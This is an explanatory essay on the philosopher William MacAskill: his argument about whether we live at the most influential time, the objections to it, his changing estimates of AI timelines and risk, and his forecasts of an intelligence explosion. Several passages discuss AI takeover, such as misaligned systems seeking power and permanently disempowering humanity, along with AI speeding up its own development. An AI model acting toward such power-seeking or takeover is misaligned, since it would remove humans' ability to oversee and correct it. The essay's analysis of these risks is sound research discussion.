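# William MacAskill's shift from broad longtermism to preparing for an intelligence explosion

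## Why did MacAskill doubt that we live at the most influential time in history?

William MacAskill is a moral philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism (EA), the project of using evidence and reason to do the most good and the movement around it. In 2019 and 2020 he argued that people alive today are probably not among the most influential who will ever live. In 2022 he published *What We Owe the Future*, a broad case for caring about the distant future. In 2025 he reassessed his earlier argument about influence. He now works at Forethought, a research nonprofit, on how the world should prepare for AI that matches human experts and for the very fast change that may follow.

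Longtermism is the view that making the long-run future go well deserves particular concern. Strong longtermism holds that long-run effects matter most in judging our actions. Both rest on the idea that civilisation might last for hundreds of millions of years, in which case nearly everyone who will ever live is yet to come. Many longtermists worry especially about AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost any cognitive task as well as a human expert, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in almost every domain. Superintelligence could follow soon after AGI if AI comes to do most of the work of improving AI and sets off an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in capabilities. One fear is AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own seize control from humans. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people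 intend.

MacAskill first posted his argument on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, in September 2019 as *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* He rewrote it as a working paper, *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, in September 2020, and published that as a chapter in a 2022 book on Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher who had written that we live during "the hinge of history".

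### Spend now or invest

The practical question was whether to spend money now or invest it and spend it later. Someone who cares about the long-run future, and doesn't mind when the good gets done, has a reason to wait. At a 5% real return, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, and if returns beat world growth by one percentage point, its share of the world economy grows sevenfold. Waiting two centuries uses up almost none of a future that lasts billions of years. So anyone who wants to spend now needs to justify it, and the obvious justification is that today's opportunities are unusually good.

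MacAskill defined a time's influentialness as how much expected good a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly then rather than investing it. He counted time spent recruiting more impartial altruists as investment too. Influence in this sense depends on what a person could do, so someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would become, and could have talked him out of politics, would have been highly influential even if they had kept quiet. It also depends on what the person knows. A hunter-gatherer whose choices could have steered all later history, but who had no way to know it, lived at a pivotal time but had little influence. The same reasoning applies to when donors should pass money on. With one unit of value at stake, a donor who has a 60% chance of spending the money well should pass it to a successor who has an 80% chance, even if doing so means losing up to 0.2 units.

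MacAskill then stated the hinge of history claim, which is that we are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live, say among the top million.

MacAskill knew of two worldviews that would support the claim that we live at the most influential time. On the Time of Perils view, a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity has had the power to destroy itself since it built nuclear weapons, will soon be able to engineer pathogens that could kill everyone, and is not yet wise enough to cope. The view holds that the danger will fall within a few centuries, as people become wiser or spread to other planets. This would make today unusually influential only if the danger is temporary and people today can do something about it. If the risk will be higher later, people living then will have more influence, and if it stays high forever, there is no long future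 to protect.

On the Value Lock-In view, we are approaching a technology that would let the people or machines in charge keep their values in control of civilisation indefinitely. MacAskill took the main version from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. In their account, an AI gains the power to improve its own intelligence, each improvement helps with the next, and within perhaps days or weeks it surpasses all of humanity combined. After that, its goals determine what happens to every resource within reach, unless humans have managed to align and control it, in which case their goals do. On this view, a graph of influentialness over a million years would be flat except for a single spike now.

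### The base-rate argument

A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before looking at the specific evidence for it. MacAskill set his using Bostrom's Self-Sampling Assumption, under which each person reasons as if they were randomly selected from everyone in their world. For example, a Scot with no other relevant information would put their chance of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland at 100 in 5.4 million.

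The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. At a billion people per century, 10,000 trillion people are still to come, and settling a thousandth of the Milky Way's stars on the same scale would raise the total to a trillion trillion. The prior probability that any given person is among the million most influential is then one in a million trillion. MacAskill also considered a case much more generous to the idea that we are that influential, with only a hundred trillion people to come. The probability is then 1 in 100 million, roughly the chance of winning a lottery.

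The usual measure of how strongly evidence supports a claim is the Bayes factor, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. (A footnote of MacAskill's mistakenly defines it as the odds on the claim given the evidence, but his arithmetic uses the standard meaning.) Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the new odds, so moving from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a factor of about 10 million. By comparison, a factor of 100 counts as "decisive", and a randomised trial that just reaches the conventional threshold of significance, a p-value of 0.05, has a factor of around 3.

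MacAskill concluded that the case for either worldview would need about three million times the weight of such a trial. The gap is smaller than it sounds, because the factors of independent pieces of evidence multiply, so fifteen independent trials would close it. But the arguments for the two worldviews are hardly comparable to independent trials, since they are informal and mostly concern things that have not happened yet, and few outside critics had examined them.

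MacAskill also thought the claim was "fishy", which is different from being improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled deck has a chance of about 1 in 10^68, yet nobody finds an ordinary jumbled order suspicious. If the cards come out in perfect order, with every suit running from two to ace, the sensible conclusion is that nobody shuffled the deck, because that is a decent rival explanation to chance. Likewise, when someone concludes that they live at the most influential time in history, bad reasoning is a decent rival explanation. Present events are more vivid than past or future ones, and people who want the world to take extinction seriously have a motive to overrate the risk. MacAskill's example of the vividness problem is Li Si, who told the ruler of Qin that the chance to unify China was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

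People can also wrongly dismiss signs that their time is unusual. A commenter on the 2019 post noted that Lucretius and Newton both explained away the inventions of their day as signs of a young world catching up, when progress was in fact speeding up. MacAskill answered that such mistakes are no reason to think it highly probable that we live at the most influential time.

### Disputes over the prior

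Toby Ord, another philosopher and co-founder of the movement, replied under the post that the argument depended mostly on the uniform prior, which he thought was the wrong one. Extinction or lock-in can happen only once, he argued, so the further off a century is, the less likely it should be to be the decisive one. Ord used Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not happened in n periods a 1 in n + 2 chance of happening in the next. *Homo sapiens* has been around for 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000. But Ord preferred to count people rather than centuries, and about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. Counted that way, the chance is about 5%, or 2.5% with a variant called the Jeffreys prior.

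MacAskill objected that a lock-in happening this century is a different claim from being among the most influential people. Ord's rule gives the wrong results for superlatives. Under it, the first human would have assigned a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever, even if they expected billions of successors. In a world of exactly three people, the rule gives chances of being the most influential that add up to three quarters, though they should add up to one because one of the three must be. In footnote 41 of the chapter, MacAskill called the proposal a red herring because the reasons to think early people matter more should be treated as evidence, not built into the prior. Ord answered that he wouldn't use the rule for arbitrary superlatives when the total population is fixed, only when that population is radically unknown or when an event's happening at one time rules it out later.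 He admitted that on his prior the decisive event would most likely have happened already. But he objected that MacAskill's prior nearly rules out extinction or lock-in in the next century before considering any evidence, and so proves too much.

Neither prior looks quite right, and this weakens MacAskill's case more than Ord's, because MacAskill's argument works only for someone almost certain of the uniform prior. Someone who gives Ord's 5% a one-in-ten weight already starts at half a percent, and evidence with a Bayes factor of about 22 would raise that to 1 in 10. MacAskill agreed in the thread that, under this sort of uncertainty, models that give weight to how early we are would outweigh his choice of prior.

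William Kiely found a different problem. In his original post, MacAskill estimated that civilisation could expect a million more centuries, so he started from a prior probability of 1 in a million that this century is the most influential. The correct prior is the average of 1/N over the possible numbers of centuries N, which short futures dominate, not 1 divided by the average of N. MacAskill conceded the mistake and in March 2020 amended the post so that the claim it discussed assumed an enormous future.

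In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, a reply in *Analysis*, Mogensen (2022) argued that this framing departs from Parfit's claim, which was that our time is decisive because humanity might not survive it. If the claim assumes that humanity survives, anyone who knew it to be true would see no urgency in preventing extinction. Mogensen suggested assuming only that the *expected* future population is astronomical, in which case Kiely's point applies again. With a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, the prior of being among the million most influential people still to come is at least 1 in 77,000, thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion. Raising that to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 8,500, which is still a lot for informal arguments to provide but far less than 10 million.

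MacAskill had in effect already answered this in his exchange with Kiely. He wrote that being the most influential person matters far less in a short history than in a long one, so longtermists should look at the worlds with vast futures. Kiely replied that a history may be short because the people who could have prevented its end saved their money instead.

In *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, Buck Shlegeris (2020) argued that most of the improbability lies in living so early in history. If the future is long, finding oneself among the first 100 billion humans is already extremely improbable. If about a tenth of those humans are alive today, living in the most influential century is only ten times as surprising as being that early. Anyone who accepts that we are early has therefore already accepted most of what makes the claim improbable. Those who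 can't accept it should suspect that the future is short or that we live in a simulation. Shlegeris added that a prior against being special also counts against patient investment, because compound growth would give early investors far better opportunities than almost anyone after them.

In his reply, MacAskill conceded that our position in time justifies a very large move away from his prior, enough to sustain the case for longtermism. But he remained suspicious of high estimates of risk. Thinking about how unusual our position is had led him to put the existential risk from nuclear war this century below 0.1%, and to take more seriously the possibility that the future may offer other ways of doing comparable good.

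Greg Lewis asked why the comparison should reach so far. A donor can't send money to the past, and probably can't send it a million years ahead. MacAskill accepted this and framed a restricted claim, that we are among the very most influential of the people who will live over the next 1,000 years. He still thought this unlikely, and he pointed out that the Bostrom–Yudkowsky story requires the full claim, so anyone who rejects that claim has to reject the story. But once the comparison stops at 1,000 years, the numbers are no longer astronomical. Ben Snodin, in *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, supposed that the next millennium contains one 20-year stretch in which altruists should spend. The prior that we are in it is 1 in 50, and two of MacAskill's clinical trials would be more than enough to raise that to 1 in 10. This is probably the most damaging objection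 to the base-rate argument for the decision about money, which the comparison was meant to inform.

### The inductive argument

MacAskill also argued, without relying on priors, that influentialness has been rising, mostly because knowledge has. Knowledge will keep growing, so later people should be able to do more good with the same resources. He gave the example of a well-educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms and that mice arose spontaneously from straw, thought slavery was natural, and could not have known how long the future might be. It would have been better for that person to pass their money on to us. Even in 1970 nobody had worked out the idea of nuclear winter, and population ethics, the study of how to value bringing more or fewer people into existence, became a serious field only after Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. Our descendants will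 presumably find equally large gaps in our knowledge.

The recent part of this trend is doubtful. Carl Shulman, a researcher MacAskill credits with influencing the argument, pointed out in a comment on the 2019 post that pioneers of computing such as Alan Turing had discussed the dangers of AI, and that farsighted people had feared engineered plagues for much of the century. Shulman thought 1960 might well have been a better time than the present for an extra altruist to work on such risks, because almost nobody else was doing so. MacAskill replied that his claim about what people could have known a few decades ago was "at least too strong, and probably just wrong". In the chapter, he concedes that these risks were knowable but still claims that little could be done about them.

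Mogensen criticized the distinction between spending and investing. MacAskill counts recruiting impartial altruists as investment, yet he treats shaping a society's values through its religions as direct spending when he calls it a possible exception to his view that 1600 was not a very influential time. It is hard to see what principle separates the two. A more serious problem is that a donor today needs to know whether spending now does more good than investing now. If the good that each can do has risen at the same rate, the rising trend for spending gives no reason to wait.

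### The argument from fast growth

MacAskill thought the best argument that we live at the most influential time came from economic growth. The world economy grows at around 3.5% a year. If it grew at even 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so the current pace must be temporary. If the future depends on how people handle a few critical technologies, they are most likely to encounter those technologies during a period of rapid invention. MacAskill thought that anyone who assigns even a 10% probability to the most influential time falling in a period of unusually high growth should assign at least a 10% probability to our time being among the most influential 10,000 years.

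MacAskill answered that this singles out the next few millennia, not the present generation. Fast change also makes long-term plans harder to carry out, which removes one of the longtermist's advantages. One commenter replied that growth had sped up by three or four orders of magnitude over human history, so an outside view (a forecast from long-run trends and base rates) should allow a good chance of another such jump within a century. The 2019 post lists this consideration among the reasons for raising one's credence, but the chapter covers it much less.

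Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used it to argue the opposite in *The "most important century" blog post series*. He argued that AI able to automate science could bring a radically unfamiliar future within this century. He replied to those who found this too wild that even if people only start settling the galaxy 100,000 years from now, we would still be among the first of a vast number of people.

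### What the argument left open

In the 2019 post, MacAskill put his credence in this being the most influential century at between 0.1% and 1%, and called the range made-up and very unstable. The chapter gives no figure. He wrote that whether the probability is 30% or just 0.1%, longtermists might still be right to put significant resources into whatever would be best if the claim were true. In practice this meant work on extinction and lock-in, where the stakes are large enough to justify acting on a small chance. But he wanted a larger share of effort to go to saving, building the movement, and research in social science and moral philosophy. When Shulman pressed him, he said he favoured a mixture, with a significant share for work on near-term risks.

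## What changed his view of AI?

In 2017, MacAskill first looked closely at AI timelines, meaning how soon human-level AI might arrive. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players the year before, and a couple of leading AI safety researchers were giving a 50% chance of human-level AI within five years. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, the careers charity he co-founded, in August 2022 that he respected these researchers but was not convinced after examining their arguments. He wrote *What We Owe the Future* partly because he wanted to work the question out for himself. Toby Ord's median estimate at the time was 15 years. In a later comment on the EA Forum, MacAskill wrote that Ord's estimate had held up pretty well, and added, "I think I was wrong in my views on timelines then."

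### His estimates from 2020 to 2026

MacAskill has given many numerical estimates about AI, and they measure different things. An existential catastrophe permanently destroys most of what humanity could have achieved, but it can happen without everyone dying, and an AI takeover might leave every human alive. His earliest figures come from a long interview, *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Later ones come from *What We Owe the Future*, from the August 2022 interview and another with 80,000 Hours in March 2025, and from comments on the EA Forum and on the discussion site LessWrong, where he posts as wdmacaskill.

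| Date | Source | What it measures | His figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Wiblin and Harris | Existential catastrophe from any cause this century | 1%, down from 20% |
| January 2020 | Wiblin and Harris | A step up in the rate of economic growth within a century | "something like 10%" |
| August 2022 | *What We Owe the Future* | Misaligned AI takeover this century | around 3% |
| August 2022 | *What We Owe the Future* | Faster-than-exponential growth this century | 30% |
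| August 2022 | 80,000 Hours | Killing of humans, if AI takes over | 50% |
| March 2025 | 80,000 Hours | Existential catastrophe from AI | 1% to 10% |
| March 2025 | 80,000 Hours | Arrival of human-level AI | a serious possibility "even in the next three or five years" |
| 2025 | wdmacaskill | Lock-in of a future with almost no value, extinction included | a little under 20% |
| 2026 | MacAskill | An event by 2100 that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation | over 50% |
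| 2026 | MacAskill | An event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars | under 1% |

MacAskill's view of how fast AI might progress changed a great deal. In 2020 he told interviewer Robert Wiblin that short AI timelines were "probably going to be quite unlikely", and that it would be very bad for effective altruism to base everything on them. In a forum comment written after his 2022 book, he said that over the previous couple of years he had come to see transformative AI within a decade as much more likely, though he still gave long timelines significant weight. In 2026 he told 80,000 Hours that he thought AI would take over more and more of the economy until it ran essentially all of it.

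His estimate of the danger from misaligned AI moved much less. His 1% estimate in 2020 covered every cause, so the 3% he gave to AI takeover alone in 2022 was a rise. But that 3% falls within the 1% to 10% range he gave in 2025, and he has said that range depends on what exactly one means by existential risk. He suspects that much of his relative optimism comes from expecting a milder intelligence explosion than some colleagues do. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, it will make three to five years of progress in one year. He puts the chance of much more progress than that at perhaps 10% to 20%.

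The two figures from 2026 are compatible because he does not equate takeover with extinction. Present-day civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so even a tiny motive, such as nostalgia or an earlier promise, would be enough for AI systems that had seized control to keep some humans around. If humans lose control, he thinks the species is more likely than not to last beyond 2100, with a chance of maybe 80% or more. The AI systems would spread to the stars either way. He expects that even if a pandemic killed everyone, another species capable of technology would probably evolve while the Earth remained habitable.

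### Why AI did not stand out in 2020

The drop from 20% to 1% startled people in the movement. MacAskill explained that the 20% had never really been his own estimate and that he had adopted it out of respect for Ord. When he began writing a book on longtermism, he started again from base rates. Judging by what is now known, he thought the existential risk over the past century was 0.1% at most. He reasoned that even a selfish United States should be willing to pay many trillions of dollars to cut its citizens' risk of extinction by one percentage point, so a high risk would mean that governments were being astonishingly irrational. He also thought people were, if anything, too cautious about new technology. He attributed 90% of the remaining risk to wartime, because countries do stupid things during wars.

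Wiblin thought it overconfident to be 99% sure of getting through such a chaotic period. He agreed that disease or nuclear war would be unlikely to kill the last few people, but he thought an AI that set out to kill everyone could hunt down survivors. He found MacAskill's number plausible if AI was set aside, so nearly all of their disagreement was about AI.

MacAskill had based most of his concern about AI on the argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but he came to think it fitted badly with deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which now dominates the field. In the classic story, someone gives a command to an agent that is already immensely powerful, and the agent follows it so literally that the result is disastrous. Real developers start with a weak system, make it stronger in stages, watch how it behaves and can switch it off. Trained systems had also turned out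 to be fairly good at fuzzy concepts such as "cat".

Safety researchers had newer arguments by then. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, feared that many slightly misaligned systems would gradually accumulate power. Researchers at MIRI, an institute that studies AI risk, feared that training a system towards one goal could leave it pursuing another, much as evolution produced humans who don't try to maximise their number of children. MacAskill thought a claim this big needed more than "a couple of blog posts". Until someone made the case properly, in his view, AI might be as important as electricity or steel, neither of which threatened human existence. Wiblin replied that people will naturally imagine many ways such a transformative technology could change the world, and that some will be wrong. That seems fair, since the failure of one argument was a reason to lower the estimate of the risk,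 but hardly a reason to lower it to the base rate for technologies like steel.

### AI in *What We Owe the Future*

MacAskill already worried more about lock-in than about machines rebelling. In 2020 he pointed out that a totalitarian government only needs to last until someone develops the technology to make it permanent. He thought cloning might be enough, because a dictator could pick the most loyal of a thousand clones as successor and give each generation the same intense moral education.

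In *What We Owe the Future*, AGI is the main route to value lock-in. Human rulers die and their successors change course, but software can copy itself and its goals indefinitely. The locked-in values could belong to a dictator, a whole society, or the AI systems themselves. MacAskill discusses entrenchment by people before AI takeover, and he objects to grouping takeover with extinction because AI agents would carry on some kind of civilisation. He writes that the transition to advanced AI determines "not whether civilisation continues but which civilisation continues", and he calls it an open question how good or bad a civilisation of AI agents would be.

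The book covers many subjects besides AI. MacAskill describes how campaigners such as the Quaker Benjamin Lay helped turn opinion against slavery, to show that moral change can depend on a few people. He also covers engineered pandemics, recovery from the collapse of civilisation, and technological stagnation. He gave stagnation a 35% probability, the highest of the paths he considered for this century. He feared it because it would leave humanity stuck for longer with the means of destroying itself, and because it might last a very long time. If a stagnation had a 90% chance of lasting two centuries and a 10% chance of lasting ten thousand years, its expected length would be more than a thousand years. Partly because of the risk of stagnation, he wrote that he didn't know whether speeding up AI would be good or bad.

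Critics inside the movement objected to the balance. Kelsey Piper's review of *What We Owe The Future* in the magazine *Asterisk* presented MacAskill's views as eccentric even within the movement he founded. She wrote that most longtermists working on AI safety fear that people will fail to give AI systems the goals they intend. MacAskill thought it considerably more likely that people would succeed and choose the wrong goals.

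A forecaster who reviewed the book on the EA Forum put the chance of misaligned takeover this century at about 35%. He reached this by multiplying six conditional probabilities:

- developers can build AI systems capable of seeking power by 2100 (80%)
- they have strong incentives to do so (85%)
- aligned systems are much harder to build than superficially attractive misaligned ones (75%)
- some deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage (90%)
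- they permanently disempower humanity (80%)
- this amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%)

The framework came from a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, whose own estimate of the total probability by 2070 had started at 5% and since risen above 10%. The reviewer put the probability of stagnation at only 5%, mainly because he expected transformative AI to arrive first. He also complained that MacAskill had buried his probabilities in an endnote, and feared that readers would feel misled when they joined the movement and discovered how much of it prioritized AI.

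MacAskill praised the review as constructive criticism but said he was too overloaded to engage with it fully. In other comments he said he had written most of the book for someone who thinks it's crazy to suppose anyone can improve the long-term future at all, and that ranking the priorities would have taken another few books. He also mentioned message testing in which the educated public responded badly to AI risk, and said that he, like most people working on existential risk, thought the large majority of that risk came from AI. His comments answer the charge that he ignored AI, but they largely support the criticism of the book's emphasis, because a reader of the main text could easily miss that he held this view.

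### The reasons he gave in March 2025

In the March 2025 interview, MacAskill described an informal contest between two ways of forecasting. Forecasters who take the outside view think we are very unlikely to live at a crucial moment, and expect technological progress to stay as steady as it has been for a century. Those who take the inside view try to understand the mechanism behind events. For example, in January and February 2020, anyone who took the exponential growth of COVID infections seriously could see that ordinary life was about to change. Both methods extrapolate trends, but different ones, and following the underlying trend can mean predicting that the more visible one will break. MacAskill thought that a group of people around effective altruism had kept getting this right, on COVID, how soon there would be a vaccine, solar power and the scaling of AI. Some had bet money on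 their views and far outperformed the market.

He said he wished he had kept score more formally, which matters because all four of his examples are successes. He dated the contest from 2017, "when I wrote that", meaning the hinge of history argument, although he published it in 2019. If the contest starts in 2017, it has to include the researchers who gave even odds of human-level AI by 2022. MacAskill now calls them remarkably insightful about scaling but "obviously quantitatively too aggressive". The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who gave 50% to an event that didn't happen scores 0.25, and someone who gave it 5% scores 0.0025, so the sceptics did much better on that question. The early existential-risk thinkers also ranked nanotechnology among the greatest dangers, and by 2022 MacAskill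 agreed that it was no longer getting much attention.

He acknowledged that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, did not share many of his new views. Later evidence on AI has supported his views, at least over short periods. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored forecasts covering 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and only company leaders had overestimated it, slightly. Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours with MacAskill, was more bullish than most, but he had predicted a score of only 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and models reached 94% by September.

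Long-range forecasts are still much later than MacAskill's. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert 2050. This is a demanding milestone, and AI could transform research well before reaching it. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave 2060 for advanced AI, though it was defined differently, so they may be moving towards his view. Todd's results are a good reason to give less weight to their dates, but not to replace 2047 with 2030, because forecasting too low a score on a benchmark over 18 months is weak evidence about how long AI will take to outperform professionals in the last and hardest occupations.

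MacAskill's second reason was that the evidence about AI was far better than in 2017. Researchers now had benchmarks that directly tested whether AI could do machine learning research, and models were doing fairly well on them. Researchers had also documented how fast computing power and the efficiency of algorithms were growing. He thought the automation of AI research was in sight. This evidence partly answers his 2020 complaint that the case for AI risk rested on fables, but it concerns what AI will be able to do and when, much more than whether it will turn against people. That may be why his timelines changed so much more than his estimate of the risk of takeover.

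The third reason was that companies are scaling up investment in AI so quickly that it is going from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. If AI took 1% of world output and spending on it doubled every year while world output stayed flat, AI would take up all of it in under seven years. Progress should therefore be unusually fast during the years of rapid scaling, and if they end without AGI, the chance of reaching it in any later year should fall.

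The investment argument is a good answer to his earlier caveat that fast economic growth singles out the next few millennia, not the present generation. It has the same form, but it shrinks the window from thousands of years to between five and ten. However, it singles out only a decade of fast progress in AI. To conclude that the decade is unusually influential, one also has to think that AGI will probably arrive within it, that the consequences will last, and that people can improve them.

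### The move to Forethought

According to his website, MacAskill was an associate professor at Oxford from 2015 to 2024 and co-founded Forethought, among other organisations. Another co-founder, Tom Davidson, models how AI might accelerate its own development. They announced the project in 2025, at first as the Forethought Centre for AI Strategy. In 2022 MacAskill had been director of the similarly named Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, which studied the much broader question of which problems matter most. He is now a senior research fellow at the new organisation, and Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists 19 articles from August 2025 to June 2026, nearly all about AI or the future it might bring. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, written with Mia Taylor, is one of them. In 2020 he had similarly complained that longtermists were giving short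 timelines too much extra weight.

MacAskill was drawn to preparing for an intelligence explosion partly because he had underestimated earlier research on AI. In 2012 and 2013 he attended five-hour seminars in Oxford on the material that became Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and found them frustrating and "pie-in-the-sky". He would have guessed that the book might sell one or two thousand copies, but it sold 200,000. In 2022 he still said he had been right to spend those years building a movement instead of being one more person in the seminar room. By 2025 he said he had "really been proved wrong" about how much such work could achieve, and hoped that early research could do for other neglected problems what Bostrom's had done for misaligned AI. He also thought the work would suit him, because the questions were messy and very broad, and a background in ethics and philosophy would help.

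## What does he expect from an intelligence explosion, and how would he prepare?

MacAskill and his Forethought colleague Fin Moorhouse set out their forecast in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They ask the reader to imagine that everything people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived by 1935. In this version of history, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later, the Second World War lasts seven months, and astronauts walk on the Moon in 1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the participants had been forced to decide within a day, they would probably have chosen something much riskier.

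The danger is that technology would speed up while people still thought, argued and learned at their usual pace and elections kept to their usual dates. If everything sped up equally, the same history would happen faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through the real century with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that a century's worth of progress in a decade was a deliberately low bar, which he hoped would be enough to persuade people to prepare. He thinks many centuries' worth in a decade is quite possible.

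### Why a century might fit into a decade

Human research effort grows by 4% or 5% a year. AI labour grows much faster, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of AI workers could grow 25-fold a year. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. Together these amount to more than a tenfold gain each year. They assume that developers use all of this gain to run more copies of their models on the same hardware, not to make the models smarter. The hardware available for running models also grows about 2.5-fold a year, which raises the tenfold gain to 25-fold.

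"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" says AI labour would grow 600 times faster than human research effort. That figure comes from dividing an annual increase of 2,400% by one of 4%, which makes the gap sound bigger than it is. Measured by doubling time, the gap is about 80-fold, since AI labour would double in under three months and human research effort doubles in about 18 years.

This matters little while AI can't do a researcher's job. But once AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers combined, research as a whole grows roughly as fast as AI's contribution does. The forecast decade starts soon after that point, whenever it comes.

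To turn research effort into progress, the authors use a standard economic model in which *A* is the level of technology and *S* is research effort:

growth rate of *A* = constant × *S*^0.75 ÷ *A*^2.4

The 0.75 reflects researchers duplicating each other's work, so 100 times as many researchers speed up progress only about 30-fold. The 2.4 reflects ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would take at least a 600-fold rise in effort, or about one doubling a year.

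In their conservative scenario, power shortages stop training runs from growing, other trends slow by about 30%, and AI never sets off a loop of self-improvement. Effort still grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold over the decade, and they calculate that this would produce more than 300 years of progress. (Their summary gives the low end as ten-billion-fold, which seems to be a slip, but the argument works with the smaller number.)

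### What could slow it down

Research also needs laboratories, equipment and time for experiments. A footnote in the June 2025 version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs 0.3, based on labour's share of research spending. If the physical inputs don't grow at all, thinking has to make an initial jump 3.7 times larger than before and then grow 43% faster. The paper rounds this up to a tenfold margin, so a century's progress in a decade would take a 10,000-fold rise in cognitive effort. The 'conservative' scenario in the paper has a rise a thousand times larger than that.

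However, this version of the model assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of lab work. The economist Phil Trammell suggested an alternative in which some experiments must be done one after another, so extra researchers eventually have almost nothing useful to do. Each tenfold rise in effort then adds about 2.6 percentage points to the growth rate of technology, which is now about 1.5% a year. A ten-million-fold rise brings the rate to 19.6%, which the authors concede is "close enough that the case no longer seems clear".

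The 19.6% rate is also reached only at the end of the decade. If effort rises steadily, growth averages about 10.6% a year, or around 70 years of progress in ten, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. That is far below the headline forecast of 300 years, which therefore depends heavily on an assumption about experiments that nobody has tested at anything like this scale. Even so, 70 years of progress in a decade would be extraordinary, and most of the case for preparing would still hold.

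MacAskill and Moorhouse also reply that AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments, and that simulations could replace some of them. They further argue that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply the century of progress even if medicine stood still. This last argument is weak. MacAskill himself told 80,000 Hours that knowing all of mathematics might change the world less than the atomic bomb did, and most of the dangers he wants to prepare for come from weapons, robots and rockets, which people have to build and test.

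Regulation could slow things too, since AI might invent thousands of drugs that still have to go through human trials. More broadly, the world might decide to hold back, which MacAskill considers the most plausible way for the explosion to come later than he expects. He pointed out that countries have refrained from cloning people even without a world government, and that China jailed the scientist He Jiankui for creating genetically edited babies. But he thinks the pressure to go ahead would keep building as the technology improved, until many countries could build a factory that copied itself every month. Cloning also offers countries very little money or military power, so their restraint is weak evidence that they would hold back on AI.

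MacAskill would welcome some slowing of the intelligence explosion. He suggested that economic growth of around 10% a year, roughly China's peak rate, would be about right.

### Three feedback loops

So far the argument has assumed that AI doesn't speed up its own development. MacAskill expects that it will, through three loops:

- **Software:** AI finds better algorithms, which make better AI, which finds still better algorithms.
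- **Chip technology:** AI designs better chips, which provide more computing power for the same money.
- **Industrial production:** AI and robots build factories, power plants and chips, which support more AI and robots.

The software loop would probably come first, because developers can run a better algorithm on existing chips immediately. But for progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort has to at least double the software's performance. If one generation of AI doubles the ability of the next, but that generation manages only a 1.5-fold improvement, progress speeds up briefly and then slows. The first successful plain-paper photocopier sped up all research a little, including research on photocopiers, but this feedback was too weak to keep photocopier progress accelerating.

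Tom Davidson, whose modelling MacAskill considers the most thorough, gives roughly even odds that the software loop would sustain itself. Even if it did, Davidson guesses it would improve efficiency about a thousandfold, comparable to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though the theoretical limit may be a billionfold away.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared past improvements in software with the growth in research effort behind them. They found that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, which makes a runaway feedback loop more likely. They also considered two obstacles: a fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training a new model can take months. They argued that better algorithms also make experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster.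 This is plausible, but algorithms would have to improve quickly enough to offset these limits while still being slowed by them.

MacAskill is most confident about the industrial loop. Two factories make twice as much as one, and output more than doubles if they also produce AI that improves the next factories even slightly. Human labour has always limited this kind of growth, and robots would remove the limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a $100,000 robot replacing a worker who earns $50,000 a year. It works nearly around the clock, so it does the work of about five people and pays for itself in under six months. Wages would presumably fall as robots became common, so this return wouldn't last, but it shows why investors would rush to build the first ones.

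They think output could double every few years or even months, and perhaps eventually much faster, since a fruit fly population can double its total mass in under a week. There is also room to grow, because capturing the sunlight that falls on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would increase the world's energy use a hundredfold.

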